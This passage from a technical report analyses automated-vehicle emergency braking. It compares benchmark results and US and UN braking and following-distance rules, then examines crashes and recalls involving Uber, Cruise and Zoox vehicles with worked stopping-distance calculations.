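In the images of real stationary vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. A quarter of the test was impossible to pass by braking, because with half a second left before collision, stopping takes at least 10 m/s². If the model never avoided a collision by steering in that quarter, it produced safe plans in about 72% of the remaining cases.

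Each model planned only once per scene. On the road it would plan again several times a second and might brake later, so the test measures the first reaction and not the outcome of the whole encounter.

### The US braking standard

The law also prescribes staged hazard tests for carmakers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amends FMVSS 127, which requires all new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that respond to vehicles and pedestrians.

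As issued in 2024, NHTSA's standard for automatic emergency braking requires a car to avoid a vehicle ahead from up to 50 mph (80 km/h) without help from the driver, and from up to 62 mph (100 km/h) if the driver also brakes. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* explains that the car must avoid all contact. The system must also operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

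A no-contact test is simple to judge but ignores how severe a collision is. A car passes if it stops a centimetre short of the target, and fails whether it touches the target at walking pace or never brakes. The test is fair only if the collision is avoidable, which the test's designer determines by choosing the speed and when the target comes into view. From 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit the target.

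Manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and NHTSA gives small-volume makers and companies that finish or alter vehicles another year. Those dates may not hold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

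### Following distance under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads without continuous driver input. It sets a minimum time headway that rises with speed for speeds up to 60 km/h. The last column shows the RSS distance with the values used earlier.

| Speed | Minimum headway | Minimum gap | RSS distance |
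|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 6.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 16 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 30 m |

The two rules are nearly the same at low speed and begin to differ as speed approaches 60 km/h. Above that speed, the regulation relies on national traffic rules.

The system must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. At 60 km/h and the minimum gap, an ego vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² has almost a second to react when the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

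The regulation treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but permits full braking when gentler braking cannot prevent a collision, which a fixed braking cap would not allow. To protect the driver behind, it also forbids the car from forcing an approaching vehicle to brake at more than 3 m/s² during an ordinary lane change.

### The cut-in criterion

When a slower vehicle moves into the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision satisfies

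$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6 \text{ m/s}^2} + 0.35 \text{ s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² at once, and the second allows for a delay. The table converts both terms into distances.

| | Closing at 5 m/s | Closing at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance lost during the delay | 1.8 m | 7.0 m |
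| Distance lost while braking | 2.1 m | 33.3 m |
| Gap beyond which the duty applies | 3.8 m | 40.3 m |
| The same limit as a time to collision | 0.77 s | 2.02 s |

At four times the closing speed, the gap is more than ten times as long. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds would match the formula only at a closing speed of 13.8 m/s.

The duty applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. If the vehicle cuts in too close and then brakes, this formula does not apply, and neither does the duty towards a braking lead vehicle, which excludes gaps that a cut-in has shortened. Brosowsky's simulator also left out this situation.

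More general duties cover situations the formulas omit. The system must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and in unlisted situations it must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. These duties are harder to test because someone has to decide what such a driver would have managed.

The regulation offers two models for that purpose. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, they separate preventable scenarios, in which the system should avoid an accident, from the rest. Alms lists three kinds of event that the models cover: a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle leaving the lane and exposing another one ahead, and a lead vehicle braking. Koopman and colleagues had warned that the RSS following distance can be insufficient in the second case.

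The system must avoid hitting a pedestrian at speeds up to 60 km/h if nothing blocks its view, the pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h, and the point of impact would be within 0.2 m of the car's centre line. ReactBench-AD uses the same walking speed (1.4 m/s). Above 60 km/h, the system only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

### Newer UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies one part of these rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, as well as a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely.

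A parallel UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is pending. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. It would be separate from Regulation 157, to which the notice announces no change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to Regulation 157 that the forum adopted in June 2025 concerns lane changes and terminology. There is no indication in either document that the following-distance table or the cut-in formula has changed.

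### What the tests assume about braking

"Avoidable" means something different in each test. The table shows how far a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) must be from a stationary obstacle under each set of assumptions.

| Rule or test | Deceleration | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReactBench-AD, unavoidable collisions | 8 m/s² | none | 25 m |
| Regulation 157, cut-in | 6 m/s² | 0.35 s | 40 m |
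| Regulation 157, detection range | 5 m/s² | about 0.6 s | 52 m |
| RSS with the values used earlier | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 65 m |

The 0.6-second delay in the third row is inferred from Regulation 157, which prescribes how far ahead the sensors must detect obstacles but does not state the delay itself. It is the travel time left after subtracting the braking distance from that detection distance.

With the cut-in figures, ReactBench-AD would have many more unavoidable cases. At half a second, a car could stop only from below 6.5 km/h, and at one second only from below 28 km/h. But every collision at 1.5 or 2 seconds would still count as avoidable, and the models mostly failed there too, so the main finding doesn't depend on which assumptions are used.

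Some vehicles cannot brake even at 6 m/s². GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) gives 5 m/s² as the minimum braking performance for buses and heavier goods vehicles. A vehicle that only just met this minimum could not satisfy the cut-in formula at a closing speed of 20 m/s, because it would need 47 m rather than the 40 m the formula allows.

Passing a braking test at one speed is weak evidence that a system will avoid a collision at higher speeds. For example, a system that always brakes at 8 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before the predicted impact, would stop in time for a stationary obstacle at any speed up to 69 km/h. From 100 km/h, it would hit the obstacle at 56 km/h. A series of tests that ended at 60 km/h would not detect this failure.

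Passing a test on a dry road also does not guarantee passing it on a wet one. If grip limits the same system's braking to 5 m/s², a car approaching at 60 km/h hits the obstacle at 32 km/h. Regulation 157 partly addresses this by requiring the system to lower its maximum speed when its detection range is shorter or its brakes are less effective. With a detection range of 150 m and a delay of about half a second, a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² should drive no faster than about 100 km/h. The cut-in formula does not adjust for these conditions. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 40.3 m, a car that reacts on time but can brake at only 5 m/s² still hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 8 m/s.

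The gains also depended on the kind of hazard. Alpamayo 2 gained 34 percentage points for a crossing pedestrian but only 16 for a standing one at the same distance, although gentler braking may be enough for someone who is about to leave the path. ReCogDrive was retrained with pedestrians and cars. When Theodoridis and colleagues put a cow, camel or other large animal in the road instead, its gain in safe plans fell from 41 to 28 percentage points.

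## Crashes and recalls on public roads

After a crash on a public road, investigators have to work out from the vehicle's logs whether braking could have prevented the collision, which the designer of a staged test knows beforehand. But they can also see how a complete system behaved in real traffic, and which of its rules produced the fatal or harmless action.

### Tempe, 2018: a second without braking

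On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an automated driving system on a modified Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) on a dry, lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed its path away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. The table is based on the log in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators reported the first two distances, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds.

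| Time before impact | Speed | Distance left | What the system concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | 107 m | a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | 74 m | a vehicle travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | 50 m | a stationary bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | 28 m | an unknown object partly in the path, to steer around |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | 22 m | a bicycle in the path: emergency, braking withheld |
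| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | 4 m | still in the path: alarm and gradual slowing |

The system detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was moving across the road.

Uber's rule defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to the limits. If not, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake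 fully just to make a collision less severe.

This rule depended on the state, but the car braked least when the danger was greatest. The next table shows how fast the car would have been going when it reached her if it had started to brake as soon as it recognised the emergency, when it was 22 m away and travelling at 19.3 m/s. The figures ignore any delay in the brakes and the extra time that braking would have given her to walk clear.

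| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What the car actually did | 17.4 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 15.5 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 10.4 m/s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 7.8 m/s |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops just in time |

(The last row uses the local police's estimate of what the car's brakes and tyres could deliver on that road.)

The limit on how quickly braking could build up raised the impact speed more than the cap on how hard the car could brake. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than it had before impact. These differences matter because a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed.

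When the one-second hold ended, the car was less than 4 m from impact. Even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced its speed by only about 1.4 m/s. The delay therefore did far more harm in this crash than the rule not to brake hard for an unavoidable collision. The rule would have mattered more if the emergency had begun two seconds before impact. The car would then have had about 19 m left after the hold, enough for hard braking to cut its speed by almost half, but the rule would still have allowed only gradual slowing.

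The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the braking system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. This is some evidence for a shield with its own sensors, although the manufacturer ran the simulation and generously assumed ideal sensors.

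Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, the companies solved both problems, so Volvo's system stayed on. Uber also removed the one-second hold, allowed full automated braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. It changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

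Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Under the new limits, a car at 25 mph needs about 11 m to stop, half the distance left when the system recognised the emergency in Tempe.

The braking rule's share of the blame is hard to determine. NTSB found that the rule had increased the risk of testing on public roads, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. For five of the last six seconds before the crash, she had been looking down towards where she kept her phone. When Uber re-ran the crash with its later software, the system recognised the pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Stopping from 20 m/s in 88 m requires a deceleration of less than 2.5 m/s², so with better perception the car would not have reached the part of the rule that failed.

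Uber withheld the brakes because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for nothing. After removing the hold, Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking, but this was at speeds up to 25 mph, where a car has to react to far fewer distant objects.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

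The pedestrian landed about 6.5 m from the point where the taxi would hit her, 0.78 seconds before impact. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). Exponent calculates that a brake request at that moment would just have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The request came 0.53 seconds later, with about 2 m left. Stopping from the taxi's speed at 8 m/s² takes about 4.6 m, so braking could no longer prevent contact, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

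Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the second impact. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that 0.78 seconds was enough. Its conclusion that an ordinary human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because Exponent allows a person 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react once she was in the lane.

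Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws attention to the taxi's earlier decision to accelerate from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The system predicted that she would be gone before the taxi arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and slow down. She left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The system had checked whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other.

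The taxi's worst decision was to pull over after the impact. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. One wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The difference in wheel speed eventually put the system into a degraded mode, which brought the taxi to a halt 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

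Under the rule behind this manoeuvre, the taxi's response depended on the type of collision. After one type, it was to make an emergency stop and stay where it was, and after a side impact, it was to pull over to the outermost lane. The system wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Developers call the intended end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but as Koopman points out, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum.

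Pulling over usually reduces risk, since a car stopped in a live lane may be hit from behind. Here it was dangerous, but neither the taxi's speed nor the gap ahead could have shown this. The taxi was stationary and the manoeuvre was slow, so a following-distance rule or a barrier on the gap ahead would have permitted it. The relevant part of the state was a person under the car, and the system had lost track of her. A camera on the left side showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

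Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise stated that a taxi with the update would have remained stationary in the same incident. Koopman argues for a broader rule, under which a vehicle that has probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move again without a remote operator's permission. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, so the rule has to keep the vehicle still until an operator responds. Waiting is dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing, so the rule also needs exceptions that depend on location.

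The record of this crash comes largely from the company. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it interviewed no regulators and excluded vehicle safety from its review. Koopman worked from the same published material, so his independent reading does not verify the data.

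### Zoox, 2024: braking in front of a motorcycle

Uber withheld braking partly because it feared false alarms. Two crashes in April 2024 show the danger of false alarms. Both involved test vehicles operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, with a safety driver on board.

According to Zoox, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when a Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) places the cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the car's traffic light turned green. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and moved from one side of its lane to the other. The system wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist ran into the car. The public filings do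 not give speeds or following distances.

How hard a car brakes can determine whether the vehicle behind hits it. For example, a motorcycle is following 5 m behind a car, both are travelling at 10 m/s, and the rider takes one second to react before braking at 8 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the motorcycle hits it at a closing speed of 8 m/s. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below about 2.5 m. A controller can choose the gentler rate only if its state includes the vehicle behind and it has determined that the road ahead allows gentler braking. According to Zoox, the car in San Francisco did not need to brake so hard.

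According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the driving system contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox took the preliminary view that neither of the two faults involved was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was low. It recalled the software for 258 vehicles in March 2025, after updating all of them.

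RSS generally makes the following vehicle responsible for a rear-end crash, whereas NHTSA examined whether the lead vehicle had needed to brake. A controller could therefore satisfy RSS and still have a defect under NHTSA's approach.

Uber and Zoox made opposite errors, and accounting for traffic behind the car would have helped with both. A false alarm does little harm when nobody is following, so the car has hardly any reason to wait before braking. It does have a reason to check an uncertain hazard again before braking if a motorcycle is 5 m behind. According to the NTSB's description, Uber's one-second hold applied whether or not anyone was following.

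### Zoox, 2025: a prediction that failed above 40 mph

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the notice manufacturers must file with NHTSA, describes the situation behind the recall. A car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi, travelling at more than 40 mph (18 m/s), may predict too confidently that the car will continue into the lane, and plan its path accordingly. When the car stops instead, the robotaxi cannot respond in time. According to Carrier Management (2025), Zoox reported that the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the other car.

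Two days after the crash, Zoox resumed driverless service where the maximum speed was below 40 mph and kept its vehicles off faster routes in Las Vegas. This simple state-dependent constraint limited where the vehicles could reach a dangerous speed. A software update for the 270 affected vehicles followed within a week.

Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the fault arose only above 40 mph, but the recall report gives no reason for this. Stopping distance may be part of it. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 20 m from 40 mph and 11 m from 30 mph, so a slower vehicle can correct a wrong prediction later and still stop in time. The prediction software may also have behaved differently at higher speeds, in which case a speed limit would avoid the fault without fixing its cause.

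### Moving off beside a fallen rider

A month later, Zoox had the opposite problem, which occurred only at very low speed. On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell directly beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that a vehicle that was stationary, travelling below 0.5 m/s or about to set off could stop detecting a person lying in certain places next to it. This was very unlikely at higher speeds. A separate system would detect an impact and alert remote staff.

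The car moved off because its world model contained nobody beside it. For a controller that checks only the gap ahead, a stationary car is in the safest possible state because its stopping distance is zero. Zoox paused all driverless operations, updated the software and resumed service on 21 May. The recall again covered 270 vehicles.

The incident closely resembles the Cruise crash, although the outcome was much milder. Both vehicles were stationary with a person on the ground where their sensors had poor coverage, and both started moving without a check. The incident happened about a year and a half after Cruise's recall. A recall requires one company to correct its own software but does not require other developers to test for the same fault.

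### Stopping in front of oncoming traffic

Stopping can also be unsafe. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. In some of them, the vehicle had also stopped in front of oncoming traffic.

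Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes: the system had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the route had changed unexpectedly, or the vehicle had made a poor attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic. In the last case, the rule against blocking the intersection led the vehicle to stop somewhere more dangerous.

The report gives no speeds or distances, but the danger depends mostly on whether the other driver can stop or steer around the robotaxi. A driver approaching at 15 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 37 m to stop. If the robotaxi comes to rest across the lane 30 m ahead, that driver will hit it unless there is room to steer around it. Braking to a halt would still seem the cautious choice for the robotaxi at every step.

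Zoox corrected some of the causes on 7 November and others on 19 December, and recalled the software on 332 vehicles. None of the 62 crossings led to a collision, but that record is statistically compatible with a collision risk of almost 5% per crossing. The evidence is even weaker for the crossings that ended with a stop, because there were fewer of them.

### How often automated vehicles are struck

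Investigating a single crash can explain a failure but doesn't show how common such failures are. The NTSB reported that Uber's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of these, another vehicle struck the test vehicle, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. The test vehicle was the striking vehicle in two. In the other two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped test vehicle.

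The 25 rear-end crashes don't prove that automated cars brake too abruptly, because the count comes with neither the miles driven nor a comparison with human drivers. Suppose human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets were struck from behind 25 times and also ran into others 25 times. Rear-struck crashes would make up a much smaller share of the human drivers' crashes, even though both groups were struck from behind equally often. The automated fleet's share would be higher because it ran into others less often.

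The count also doesn't separate vehicles hit while waiting at a red light from vehicles hit just after braking. A crash half a second after hard braking may reveal a lot about how the car chooses its actions, but a crash into a car that has been stopped for ten seconds reveals little. To find out whether automated braking causes crashes, researchers would need the rate per mile for each kind of crash, along with the rates for human drivers on similar roads at similar times of day.

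Official crash reports may miss some relevant cases. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA found that Zoox's braking had contributed to four collisions, one of which, it said, was not reportable under that order. The agency found these events by asking Zoox for every case of hard braking above certain thresholds. This is a better way to find relevant cases, but it depends on data that only the company holds.

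Severe crashes are too few to give a useful rate. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If the count and mileage are right, one event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million miles. The figure also combines all of Cruise's driving, so it does not give the risk in any particular state, such as pulling away after a collision, which a vehicle may do only a few times in a million miles.
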